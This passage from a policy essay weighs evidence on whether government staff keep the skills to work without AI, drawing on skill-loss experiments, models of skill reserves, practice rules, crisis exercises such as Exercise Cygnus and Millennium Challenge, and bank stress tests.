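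Participants may have done worse partly because they tried less hard. They could skip problems, and their pay did not depend on correct answers. After losing the AI, people in the reading experiment skipped 8 percent of questions, compared with 1 percent in the control group. In all three experiments, the increase in skipping was about half as large as the fall in correct answers, although the increase in the larger fractions experiment could have been due to chance. Officials can't skip claims as casually as online participants can skip fraction problems, so a ministry might see a smaller loss.

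A larger experiment found no harm. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from a fictional boss by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution. Some had an assistant based on GPT-4.1, but everyone answered follow-up questions without it immediately afterwards. Among people with less education, those given AI scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on these questions than those who were not. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average, and 0.17 is a small difference.) Among people with more education, the difference was 0.07, which could easily be due to chance.

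These follow-up questions were about the same business problem, so a participant who had read the AI's diagnosis could repeat it. Cruces and colleagues therefore say the gains "carry over" and avoid calling them learning. A similar test in the ministry would ask caseworkers to explain a decision they made with AI that morning. Liu and colleagues set new problems, which is closer to giving caseworkers claims they haven't seen.

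In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 participants also solved new problems, but were paid for correct answers. They put six objects in order from a list of clues, first unaided, then for 20 minutes in which two of the three groups could buy hints from a simulated AI, then unaided again. All three groups were about equally accurate in the last phase, but people who had been offered cheap hints took an average of 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 seconds for the group that never had the AI. A test that scored only accuracy would not detect this slowdown. A caseworker who slowed down by the same proportion would decide 16 or 17 claims a week instead of 20.

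Wu and colleagues also tried to predict each person's final performance from the middle phase. Their predictions were too high for people who had bought hints and too low for those who had not. A manager who estimates how well staff would work without AI from how well they work with it is likely to make the same mistake.

These results can be reconciled fairly well, because harm appears when the later task is new and the person let the AI do the earlier work. In the larger fractions experiment, people who said they had mostly asked for answers later solved 65 percent of problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group. In Argentina, people who got a lot of help and spent a long time on the task scored 0.73 standard deviations above a baseline group on the follow-up, compared with 0.07 for those who got as much help but hurried.

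People chose how to use the AI in both cases, so those who asked for answers may have cared less. Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers chose at random how to steer people's use of AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) identified six, and in four of them, learners steered away from letting the AI do the work scored higher later.

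Contractor and Reyes also ran their own experiment, in which 211 American undergraduates had 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. On a test taken without AI a week later, students who had been allowed to use AI while studying and writing scored 3.9 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 50 percent. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, but it fits the average gain of 0.19 standard deviations in 14 other studies. Many of those studies tested AI tutors designed to teach, whereas a ministry buys software to clear claims, and the officials who use it have less reason to ask it for explanations.

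Some evidence comes from law, where the work is more like that of officials. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a randomised study of about 100 law students, in which those who had used AI to synthesise legal materials did better on a later legal analysis without it. The study divided the work into unusually tidy steps, whereas a partner at a law firm would just ask for a memo. In a reply published by the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026), the researchers acknowledged that dividing the work this way might be one reason for the good result.

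The most relevant trial followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. The Signal, a newsletter, reports that lawyers who had been given AI then scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than the control group on a test taken without it. Senior lawyers gained 0.45. Among juniors, both good and poor results became more common, and Contractor and Reyes report no overall improvement for juniors in their summary of the trial. Autor's registration of the trial, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, describes a plan to train the lawyers in how best to use the tool, which many offices would not do. Still, this is good evidence that professionals can use AI for months without getting worse at their jobs.

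The evidence is less reassuring about a ministry twenty years into stewardship. The senior lawyers learned to draft patents before they had AI, and everyone who learned that way will eventually retire. The junior lawyers are a better guide to the later workforce, and their results were mixed after only three months.

### The colonoscopy study

Evidence that AI erodes an established skill comes mainly from one study of doctors. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, at several centres that had introduced AI to point out suspicious growths. They counted only procedures done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of these procedures before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4 percent afterwards.

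The detection rate fell by about a fifth among experienced specialists, as one would expect if they had come to rely on the AI, but a before-and-after comparison can't show that they had, because the patients may also have changed. Suppose a doctor always finds an adenoma in 80 percent of the patients who have one. If 35.5 percent of patients have adenomas, the doctor's detection rate is 28.4 percent. If only 28 percent of the next group have them, the rate falls to 22.4 percent. These are the same two rates the study found, with no change in the doctor's skill.

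*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections to the colonoscopy study. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect detection, and the study covered only 19 doctors. It did not report how long they took to withdraw the camera, which is when they look for growths. The number of adenomas found per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is odd if the doctors had lost skill. But with only 19 doctors, the study could have missed a real fall in those measures.

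A control group would deal with most of these problems. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) recommends introducing the AI to teams in random order. Researchers would test all the teams without the AI, on comparable cases, throughout the rollout. At any given time, some teams would have had the AI for a year and others for a month or not at all, so researchers could separate the effect of using it from changes that affect every team. A government about to introduce AI in forty benefits offices could do this for little more than the cost of the tests, but it would have to start before every office has the AI.

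### Civil servants and the problem with volunteers

No published trial appears to have taken AI away from civil servants after a period of use and then compared them with colleagues who had not used it. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026) warns that caseworkers could lose skills by handing critical tasks to AI, but it doesn't measure the loss.

Existing trials measure what AI adds to officials' performance. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports a randomised trial at Ireland's central bank, in which 143 staff did a document task and a data task. AI could improve their performance significantly, depending on the task. The registered plan for an Australian trial, *Investigating the productivity impact of Generative AI in the public sector*, assigns each public servant four fictional tasks, two with AI and two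 without, for other public servants to grade. This design can estimate how much worse officials perform without the tool, but not whether months of using AI changed their skills. The largest exercise covered 20,000 British civil servants. Microsoft, which sells the tool, says it showed that they could each save nearly two weeks a year. None of these studies measures how well officials would work without AI after using it for five years.

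Anyone who runs the missing trial will face a problem that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, met with software developers. Its study in early 2025 found that AI made experienced developers about 19 percent slower. In August 2025 it began a second study with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

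In February, METR (2026) announced that the new results were unreliable, mainly because developers did not want to work without AI. One compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. More developers declined to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Some were less likely to finish a task if they were randomly assigned to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

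The developers could still program without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without, so he expected to be able to finish them unaided. But the study lost the people and tasks for which AI made the most difference, so METR thinks its estimated speed-ups, 18 percent for returning developers and 4 percent for new ones, are probably too low.

In a ministry, the same selection would make unaided capacity look higher than it is. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 caseworkers can decide 15 claims a week without AI, and the other 500, who have come to depend on it, can decide 3. The true average is 9, but the ministry needs 10 to keep waits tolerable through eight weeks without AI. If the ministry asks for volunteers and 300 of the stronger caseworkers come forward but only 100 of the weaker ones, the volunteers average 12, so the ministry passes.

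Letting volunteers choose their claims would inflate the result further, since they would tend to leave out the ones they usually give to the AI. Dropping unfinished claims from the count would also inflate it. Nobody in this example is trying to cheat, and the organisers might not notice anything wrong.

Unlike METR, a ministry can order its employees to take part. It should draw both staff and claims at random, and count abandoned claims as undecided. If some staff still refuse, it should report a range. If 400 volunteers average 12 claims each and nothing is known about the other 600 staff, the test shows only that the whole office can average at least 4.8. METR's list of alternatives includes short, intensive experiments and giving everyone the same fixed tasks. Both suit a ministry, where a week of unaided work is easier to arrange than a year, although a short test would not show whether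 people could keep working that way.

### How much skill to hold in reserve

Counting claims measures speed. To measure quality, Gan and Gan propose testing whether people can detect errors without their usual automated checker. The organisers take files whose correct answers they know, plant errors in some of them and ask staff to find the faulty ones. They must count false alarms as well as detections, because someone who rejects every file will catch every error.

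The test combines the two rates in one number, called *d′* ("d-prime"):

*d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

Here *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It turns 50 percent into 0 and 5 percent into −1.645. Staff who catch half the errors and wrongly flag 5 percent of error-free files therefore have a *d′* of 1.645, whose square is 2.71.

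Squaring the scores is useful because, in the model, the squared scores of independent sources of evidence add up. Suppose untrained people looking at the same files would have a squared score of 0.25. Trained skill then contributes the other 2.46 of the staff's squared score, which Gan and Gan call capability. If the same staff catch 91.1 percent of errors with the automated checker, their squared score is 8.96, so the checker contributes 6.25. To catch 90 percent without it, they would need a capability of 8.31, more than three times what they have.

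This is a practical way to measure unaided capacity for one kind of work, but it needs many files. With 100 faulty files and 100 sound ones, the standard error of the squared score is about 0.8. That is precise enough to show that these staff are far from catching 90 percent of errors, but not to detect a few months of gradual decline. The test also doesn't measure whether staff would catch mistakes that nobody thought to plant, and catching an error in someone else's benefit decision is easier than writing a new benefit rule.

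Gan and Gan then use the model to show how buying a better checker can leave an organisation weaker when the checker fails, because staff skill adds less when the checker already catches almost everything. With false alarms held at 5 percent, adding one unit of capability to untrained staff catches about 115 more errors in every thousand with the weakest checker in the model, but only two or three more with the strongest. With no checker at all, it would catch about 173 more, but nobody sees that benefit while the checker is working.

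An organisation that weighs the cost of practice against the harm from errors will therefore cut practice as its checker improves. The table shows simulated results after the checker has worked for a long time without interruption.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
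| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The simulated managers foresee the loss of skill and bear the full consequences of every error, but they still choose to have no practice because the checker fails too rarely to make it worthwhile. Over a long history that includes failures, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the weakest, though it does much worse than the other when the checker fails.

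A right to refuse renewal has to work at the moment people use it, however unlikely that is, whereas many services can be judged by their average performance. Gan and Gan compare the policy with a rule that staff must always be able to catch at least half of errors unaided. The rule adds about 15 percent to costs with the strongest checker and nothing with the two weaker ones, because those organisations already meet it. A government that wants to keep the option of refusing should expect it to cost more as the AI improves, and should not expect its agencies to pay for it voluntarily.

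An easier emergency measure is for staff to flag files more readily. If they flag 20 percent of correct files instead of 5 percent, the organisation with the strongest checker catches 50.6 percent of errors when that checker fails, up from 21.5 percent. But in a benefits ministry, this means sending many correct decisions back for review while claims pile up.

The model makes assumptions that could fail. Some tools make expert judgement more valuable, which would give an organisation using them a reason to keep its experts. A weak checker and human skill can reinforce each other when the limit on false alarms is very strict. The model also assumes that everyone knows when the checker has failed.

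Promising to retrain people after the AI has gone doesn't remove the need for a reserve. Gan and Gan illustrate this with simple arithmetic. Suppose the organisation needs a capability of 1, keeps 90 percent of its capability from one period to the next, and gets nothing from new training until four periods after the AI is lost. It has to make decisions now and in each of the next three periods. If it starts with exactly 1, it falls to 0.9, 0.81 and then 0.729. To have 1 left for the fourth decision, it must start with

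*1 / 0.9³ = 1.372*

or 37 percent more than it needs on the day. In general, the requirement is divided by the surviving share once for every period of waiting after the first.

Suppose staff are required to catch half of all errors. Those who just meet that standard on the first day would be catching about 41 percent by the fourth decision. They would need to start at about 60 percent to finish at 50. A ministry whose staff just meet the standard when tested the day before they lose the AI should therefore be counted as failing.

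The 10 percent loss and the four-period delay are made-up values, and a "period" could be a month or a year. A ministry would have to measure its own values by testing the same people repeatedly and recording how long trainees take to become competent. It could hold less if more trained staff were already due to arrive, or if doing the work by hand restored people's skill. If the date of a refusal were fixed well in advance, training could start early enough to make most of the extra 37 percent unnecessary.

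### Jobs that require recent practice

Some professions already have rules to stop skills from fading. According to Gan and Gan, American rules require a licensed nuclear reactor operator to work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. Every operator also takes an operating test each year and practises specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary. An airline pilot may fly passengers only after making three take-offs and landings in that type of aircraft in the previous 90 days.

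Some evidence supports requiring recent practice. In a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent flying was a better predictor of how well they handled a manual landing approach than total experience was. Pilots with more recent practice may differ in other ways, so the study doesn't prove that practice was the reason they performed better.

Seven 8-hour shifts come to 56 hours, about a tenth of a full-time worker's quarter. A ministry that copied the reactor rule would have each caseworker decide claims without AI for roughly one day every two weeks, sit an annual test with planted errors and work under supervision after failing it. Whether a tenth is enough depends on how fast the skill fades. In a simulation in *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026), a workforce that did 20 percent of its tasks without AI kept 92 percent more of its capability than one with no such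 rule. The simulation's rates of forgetting are based on very few observations, including the disputed colonoscopy result, so the figure is only illustrative and can't be used to set a rule.

Someone also has to check that the practice happens. In 2013, an increase in manual handling errors led the US Federal Aviation Administration to encourage airlines to have pilots fly more by hand. Three years later, a government auditor found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand and had no process to ensure that they stayed proficient at doing so.

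Logged hours alone don't guarantee ability, and staff who know the form of an annual test may learn to pass it without being able to do the job. Reactor operators' work is specified well enough that engineers can build a simulator of it. A simulator for rewriting a benefit system after a recession would be much harder to build, because people disagree about the right answer.

### From good caseworkers to a working ministry

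Testing each official separately can overstate how much work the ministry could do without AI, even if every test is accurate. Suppose the 1,000 caseworkers can each decide 20 claims a week unaided, or 20,000 in total. If 30 payment officers must approve the decisions and each can approve 400 a week, only 12,000 claimants get paid. The average caseworker still scores 20, and training the caseworkers further would not get more claimants paid. *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) reaches a similar result in a theoretical model of a whole economy, where productivity is especially sensitive to thinly staffed tasks.

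Gan and Gan describe a real case at ICLR, a machine learning conference, where submissions rose by 59.8 percent between 2024 and 2025 and the number of reviewers more than doubled. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviewers' reports and help decide on papers, rose by only 31.9 percent, so each handled an average of 14.1 papers instead of 11.6. Counting only reviewers would have suggested that capacity had outgrown demand. A ministry should first test the jobs with the fewest people in them, including those that AI now does so well that officials no longer think of them as jobs.

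Having several officials check the same work can make an institution look more reliable than it is. If three officials each catch half of all errors and their mistakes are independent, only one error in eight gets past all of them. But if all three learned the work from the same AI and miss the same things, half the errors get through. Their individual scores would be the same either way, so the organisers would have to compare which errors each person missed.

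Some of what makes a ministry work is also hard to test on paper. Autor (2026), in *LAIbor Economics*, describes tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has fully written down and that people often learn through immersion and practice. An experienced official knows which employers send unreliable wage records and whom to call at the tax office when two files conflict. A test that supplies complete files doesn't require that knowledge. If the AI has been resolving these conflicts for ten years, the official may no longer know anyone at the tax office.

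Officials also have to coordinate their work, which Gan and Gan explicitly leave out of their model. Without the AI, somebody must decide which claims come first, move staff between offices and notice when two teams apply a rule differently. These tasks arise only when many people are working at once. If an AI has been doing them, the institution may be left with many competent caseworkers but no one who has ever coordinated their work.

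Finally, a person can know the right answer and lack the authority to act on it. An appeals officer may see that a rule produces absurd payments, but only a minister or a legislature can change it. The minister or legislature will want advice from lawyers and a cost estimate from the finance ministry, whose staff may disagree with each other. Testing the minister, the lawyers and the finance staff separately would not show whether they could agree on a new benefit rate before the next payments were due.

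## Tabletop exercises and wargames without AI

Organisers can test whether a minister, lawyers and finance staff could agree in time by putting them in one room with a simulated crisis and a deadline. Governments have long rehearsed for pandemics, attacks and wars this way. Banning AI from these exercises can help test part of an institution's capacity to work without it.

### What players can and can't show

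A tabletop exercise is a discussion. Exercise control (the people who write the scenario, run the session and judge the result) describes a situation, and the players say what they would do. Exercise control then announces the next development, which it has usually written in advance. DVIDS's *NMRTC Twentynine Palms conducts influenza pandemic tabletop exercise to bolster emergency readiness* (2026) describes an exercise at a US Navy medical command in California. The staff had arrangements to send patients to other hospitals nearby, and the discussion highlighted that a pandemic could fill those hospitals too.

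In a wargame, the players' decisions change what happens next, usually because an opponent reacts to them. A computer model, a set of rules or an experienced judge determines the outcome of each move. In a wargame for a benefits ministry, some players could act as fraudsters who notice that checks on claims have stopped, or as a tax office with its own backlog.

Suppose the ministry described earlier holds a tabletop exercise in which it loses all its AI for eight weeks. The head of claims wants to pay the most urgent cases first, the lawyers doubt that the law allows it, and nobody knows who can settle the question. The head of payments asks for a list of claimants with children and learns that only the AI could produce one. Meanwhile, two regional offices have announced different rules. Exercises are good at revealing unclear authority, missing information and poor coordination, which separate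 interviews with the same people could easily miss.

Neither a tabletop nor a wargame shows whether 1,000 caseworkers could carry out the players' decisions. When the minister orders them to decide claims by hand, exercise control has to assume how fast they will work. As in the earlier example, the ministry would cope at 20 claims per caseworker per week and fail at 8, even if the players made the same decisions. Exercise control should therefore take this rate from a test of randomly chosen caseworkers, not from the ministry's plan.

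*The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response to a mass casualty terrorist incident* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes discussions from operations-based exercises, in which staff do their jobs in real time. Operations-based exercises have exposed errors that discussions and ordinary work had missed. *Patient-zero Drill Put Health Facilities to the Test* (LampLighter, 2026), a forum post relaying an Ars Technica report, describes a recent test in which actors with makeup and fake symptoms went into 73 American health care facilities. Forty percent of the facilities failed, a rate that managers could not have measured through discussion alone.

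### Two exercises before COVID-19

In October 2016, more than 950 people from British government and public services took part in Exercise Cygnus. The three-day exercise centred on four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis centre. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024), the scenario began in the seventh week of a flu pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths.

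The organisers concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Their 22 detailed lessons covered a shortage of spare capacity in hospitals, social care and services that deal with the dead. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, which would have needed a lot of help to take them. These warnings proved right, and the Inquiry found that fragile, understaffed health and care services made it harder to control infection and expand capacity.

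Just as importantly, Cygnus gave the players no chance to try stopping the virus early, because the scenario started in week seven. No British exercise before COVID-19 rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns, and the government had to build large-scale testing from scratch. Earlier in 2016, a smaller exercise on MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus, had included a discussion of South Korea's quarantine of about 17,000 people. Nobody in the health department or its public health agency considered the two exercises together and asked how Britain might halt a new disease that could cause a pandemic.

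An exercise about losing AI could have the same gap. If it starts with the AI already gone and staff working by hand, nobody has to notice that the AI is failing or decide to switch it off.

Cygnus also tested the centre of government more than the people who would do most of the work. Only 8 of the 42 local resilience forums, which bring together local emergency services and other public bodies, took part.

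The US health department, HHS, ran Crimson Contagion in stages during 2019. Slides from the City of Chicago (2019) list an internal tabletop in January, another with Chicago and Illinois in April, a federal seminar in May and a four-day functional exercise in August. In the scenario, tourists spread a new flu from China, and officials expected 110 million Americans to fall ill, according to HuffPost. The key findings in HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) begin with legal powers, funding and planning. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, participants were also unclear about the roles of different federal agencies and what information to pass on to them.

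In October 2019, the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first in the world for epidemic readiness. The draft report on Crimson Contagion, dated the same month, described an exercise that had shown the country was unprepared. This doesn't prove that exercises are generally more accurate than written assessments, but it suggests that making agencies work together can reveal problems that 140 separate questions do not.

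### What governments did with the findings

The warning from Cygnus was mostly correct and came more than three years before COVID-19, but the government acted on little of it. In February 2017, a committee of ministers discussed pandemic flu without mentioning the exercise's main conclusion. The committee asked for a board to continue the work and then never met again. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. By June 2020, work on 14 of the 22 lessons was still incomplete.

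Officials told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had taken up their staff. One minister argued that those preparations had left Britain "match fit" for COVID-19, because the government had recruited about 15,000 people it could redeploy. The Inquiry accepted that some benefits had followed, but concluded that the board would have missed its deadline anyway. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, said he had found the board's existence reassuring.

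The complaint against the American government is similar but weaker. HuffPost, citing the *New York Times*, reported that the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons from Crimson Contagion. But the August exercise took place only five months before the first American case of COVID-19, and HHS's final report is dated the same month as that case, which left too little time to repair a national funding system.

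The finding of one police exercise matched a later failure more closely. In May 2016, Greater Manchester Police rehearsed a terrorist attack on a shopping centre, and the force duty officer, who had to coordinate the early response, was overwhelmed. A year later, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. Within 26 minutes, the duty officer was struggling to manage all his roles, and others found it hard to reach him by phone, according to Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’*. He denied having been overwhelmed, but the public inquiry's chairman ruled that he had too much to do. The force admitted that it had not acted on lessons from earlier exercises about the burden on this post.

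These cases suggest that governments need to hold an exercise long before the renewal date. A ministry that found 22 faults nearly four years before the vote and fixed them at the British pace would still have 14 left when people voted. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that the Inquiry wants a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with each government publishing its findings within three months and an action plan within six.

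Britain has since corrected some of the faults in Cygnus's design. Exercise Pegasus, held on three days in September and October 2025, used a fictional enterovirus instead of flu and covered the disease's emergence and containment as well as its later spread (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The government planned a final phase on recovery for summer 2026 and promised the full report for that winter (Parallel Parliament, 2026), more than a year after the October session. It has already used interim findings in its new pandemic strategy.

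### Free play and a scripted result

An exercise can also produce a result that the players did not cause. In July and August 2002, the US military ran Millennium Challenge, a $250 million wargame with more than 13,500 personnel at 25 locations. It was meant to assess a new way of fighting called "rapid decisive operations". Lieutenant General Paul Van Riper of the Marines commanded the enemy side, known as Red. According to the National Security Archive (2024), Red used commercial ships and other unconventional means to defeat the simulated American battle group in ten minutes.

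Van Riper described what followed in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which remained secret until 2024. A retired naval officer examined the missile hits and judged that the American side, Blue, had lost several major warships and amphibious ships. After working out how many ships Blue needed to continue the exercise, exercise control ruled that it had lost only four, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. The officer later discovered that the computer model had wrongly prevented Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft, but removing those hits saved only one ship.

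Exercise control also restricted what Red could do. Red could not start any significant attack between nine at night and nine in the morning, although the exact rules changed twice in two days. On 29 July, the exercise director began giving instructions directly to Van Riper's staff. For the rest of the game, the director and Blue's senior adviser set the main conditions on the battlefield, regardless of what Red's commander decided.

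This is the difference between a scripted result and free play, in which outcomes follow from the players' decisions. Exercise control had practical reasons to intervene. It lacked the staff to run Blue's side around the clock, and real troops were taking part in live events that had to match the simulation. Ending the exercise early would also have deprived thousands of people of much of the practice they had come for. But these reasons did not require anyone to treat Blue's later progress as evidence that the new way of fighting worked.

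U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* nonetheless calls the event the most extensive and realistic assessment of its concepts to date. The exercise's analysis plan had defined success as validating, refining, modifying or revising the main concept, and did not include rejecting it. Van Riper, who called the exercise rigged, was hardly neutral either. But his report rates the effect of each restriction, so readers can see which conclusions might still hold. For example, he thought that biased news coverage in the game mattered little, but that "absolutely no conclusions" should follow from Blue's apparent success at missile defence.

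A ministry's organisers would also be tempted to restore payments and carry on if the payments collapsed on the first morning and the minister had set aside three days. They could do that honestly by recording the collapse as the result, announcing the reset and treating the remaining days as training.

### How much one exercise proves

Most research on exercises is about whether they are good training. But an exercise can measure an institution's capacity to govern without AI only if performance in it predicts performance in a real crisis. There is little evidence on either question, partly because real emergencies are rare.

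One of the better studies concerns the Manchester bombing. Two months before the attack, health staff in the city took part in a tabletop exercise with about 400 imaginary casualties and a real-time exercise with 187. Skryabina and colleagues later surveyed 86 people who had responded to terrorist attacks that year, nearly all of them in Manchester, and interviewed 21. Staff who had attended an exercise felt better prepared than those who had not, and some described using plans they had just practised. Skryabina and colleagues call this "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response, but their survey measured staff knowledge and self-rated preparation and performance, not patient outcomes. The staff who attended may also have already been more experienced.

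Reviews have found little stronger evidence. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes the effect of exercises on real emergencies as an underdeveloped area of research. It reviewed 15 studies to find better ways to design exercises, and ten of them each evaluated a single exercise. *Hospital preparedness exercises for paediatric mass casualty incidents* (Baxter, Ahmed and Lee, 2026) found 17 studies, all observational, and could not combine their results statistically. On prediction, *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* (Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger, 2014) noted that little research explained what conclusions the data from a simulated emergency could support.

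Even in a well-designed exercise, one team's result is weak evidence of how well a ministry would perform. Suppose judges score teams from the ministry out of 100, the pass mark is 60 and the average team would score 55, so the ministry should fail. Some teams have a better finance officer or a more decisive chair, so suppose also that scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. A single team chosen at random would then pass 37 percent of the time, while the average of nine teams would pass only 16 percent of the time. Governments rarely run the same crisis nine times, because senior officials are busy and large exercises are expensive. Even nine results would cover only one crisis, and a ministry that handled a sudden outage well might handle a recession badly.

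### Comparing teams with and without AI

A randomised trial could measure unaided capacity much better than a single exercise. The organisers would start with teams that already work together, since strangers would lack the habits and contacts that colleagues have. They would pair teams by experience and type of work, then toss a coin to decide which team in each pair kept its usual AI. Both teams would face the same crisis, with the same files and the same people playing the outside world.

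In the benefits ministry, the crisis might be a sudden rise in unemployment. Each team would have three days to set an emergency payment, estimate its cost, check that it was legal and tell caseworkers how to apply it. The organisers would count some households twice in one of the finance files, so the judges could record who noticed. The judges would score the quality of the decisions, the number of errors and the time taken, using rules the organisers had written beforehand.

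The judges should not know which teams had AI. Polished or unusually long memos could give it away, so every team should submit its decisions on the same short form. The organisers could also ask the judges to guess which teams had AI. If they guess much better than chance, the scoring was not blind.

The main result is whether the unaided teams reach a minimum standard that the organisers set in advance. Comparing them with the teams that use AI helps to explain that result.

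| | Teams with AI reach the minimum | Teams with AI fall short |
|---|---|---|
| **Unaided teams reach it** | These officials can manage this crisis without AI | The AI may be making the work harder |
| **Unaided teams fall short** | These officials depend on AI for this crisis | The crisis may be too hard, or the officials weak even with help |

To estimate how many teams the trial needs, suppose again that scores have a standard deviation of 15, and that the organisers want to detect a difference of 10 points between teams with AI and teams without. Ignoring any benefit from matching, the usual formula for the number of teams on each side is

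*n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (15 / 10)² ≈ 35*

The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. A correction for small samples raises the answer to about 37 teams in each group. With six officials per team, the trial would need 444 people, which would be hard for one ministry to supply.

The trial needs fewer teams if each one faces two comparable crises, one with AI and one without, in random order. Each team then serves as its own comparison. If teams' two scores have a correlation of 0.6, about 17 teams, or 102 officials, are enough. Teams may do better in the second crisis because of practice, but the random order keeps this from favouring either condition. An AI could write the many equivalent crises such trials would need, though it would then have helped design the test.

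Either version measures how much worse teams perform when AI is taken away, not whether they have lost skills lastingly. The unaided teams would need to work with no AI at all, which rules out the assistants on their phones and any AI-written briefings from colleagues outside the room.

No published study appears to have run this trial with government officials. The closest is *Human Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence* (2025), which had teams manage a simulated spill under four conditions. In the first, three human experts worked with shared spreadsheets, static maps and a text chat. In the second, five AI agents worked alone after a human had set the goal. In the third, a human commander accepted or rejected the agents' complete plan. In the fourth, the three experts and five agents worked together on a purpose-built system. The study uses the human-only team to represent work before AI.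 An office that loses AI after relying on it for ten years could do much worse than that team, because it may no longer have current spreadsheets or anyone used to working from them.

Teams don't always perform better with AI. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task Affects Team Performance* (2025), all-human teams performed better overall than teams that included an AI, though the difference wasn't significant on easy tasks. But the AI in that study replaced a person, whereas a ministry that loses its AI doesn't gain an official. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) counted 58 team arrangements in experiments and found that 34 paired one person with one AI, most often in a game. Results from such small teams can't show how a minister, a legal department and a finance office would work together.

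Governments have begun to hold exercises about AI, but most do not test whether institutions could govern without it. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions that RAND Europe and its partners ran with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members whose government had backed an AI model that criminals were now using for cyberattacks. They spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and they had to rely on the developer's account of the model's risks. The findings are useful for understanding how governments would respond to dangerous AI, but officials could do well in such an exercise even if their own departments could not function for a day without AI.

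## Switching AI off in a working ministry

The most direct way to find out whether a department could function without AI is a switch-off test, in which the organisers cut off the AI while staff go on serving real members of the public. The organisers can then count how many claims staff decide, instead of assuming a number as they must in a tabletop exercise. But real claimants suffer if the staff can't cope.

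Banks and armies have run related tests for years. Bank supervisors have found it hard to choose a scenario and a pass mark, and the US military has seen what happens when it cuts the power to its own bases.

### Bank stress tests

In a bank stress test, supervisors write a severe but plausible scenario, such as a two-year recession, and each bank calculates how much it would lose. Capital is the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Supervisors measure it as a share of the bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more. Suppose a bank has €9 billion of capital and €100 billion of assets weighted this way. A €4 billion loss in the scenario would cut its ratio from 9 percent to about 5 percent, so it would fail a test with a pass mark of 6 percent. Supervisors set the pass mark in advance and publish the results so that investors can judge each bank.

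In July 2010, European supervisors published stress test results for 91 banks, which held 65 percent of the EU's banking assets. The test assumed that economic output after two years would be three percentage points lower than in the main forecast. The Committee of European Banking Supervisors' *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010) reports that seven banks fell below the 6 percent capital threshold, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. By the end of November, both were waiting for a bailout, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Irish case casts doubt on EU bank’s stress test* (2010).

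The test had measured capital but not liquidity, which is whether a bank has the cash to repay people who want their money back. Investors were increasingly withdrawing money from Irish banks as deposits and bonds came due, even though the government had guaranteed them, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *The Financial Measures Programme Report* (2011). The Irish Times' *Bank of Ireland and AIB make the cut* reported that AIB passed on the basis that it would raise another €7.4 billion, as its national regulator had already ordered. A ministry would make the same mistake if it counted 500 caseworkers it was still planning to hire.

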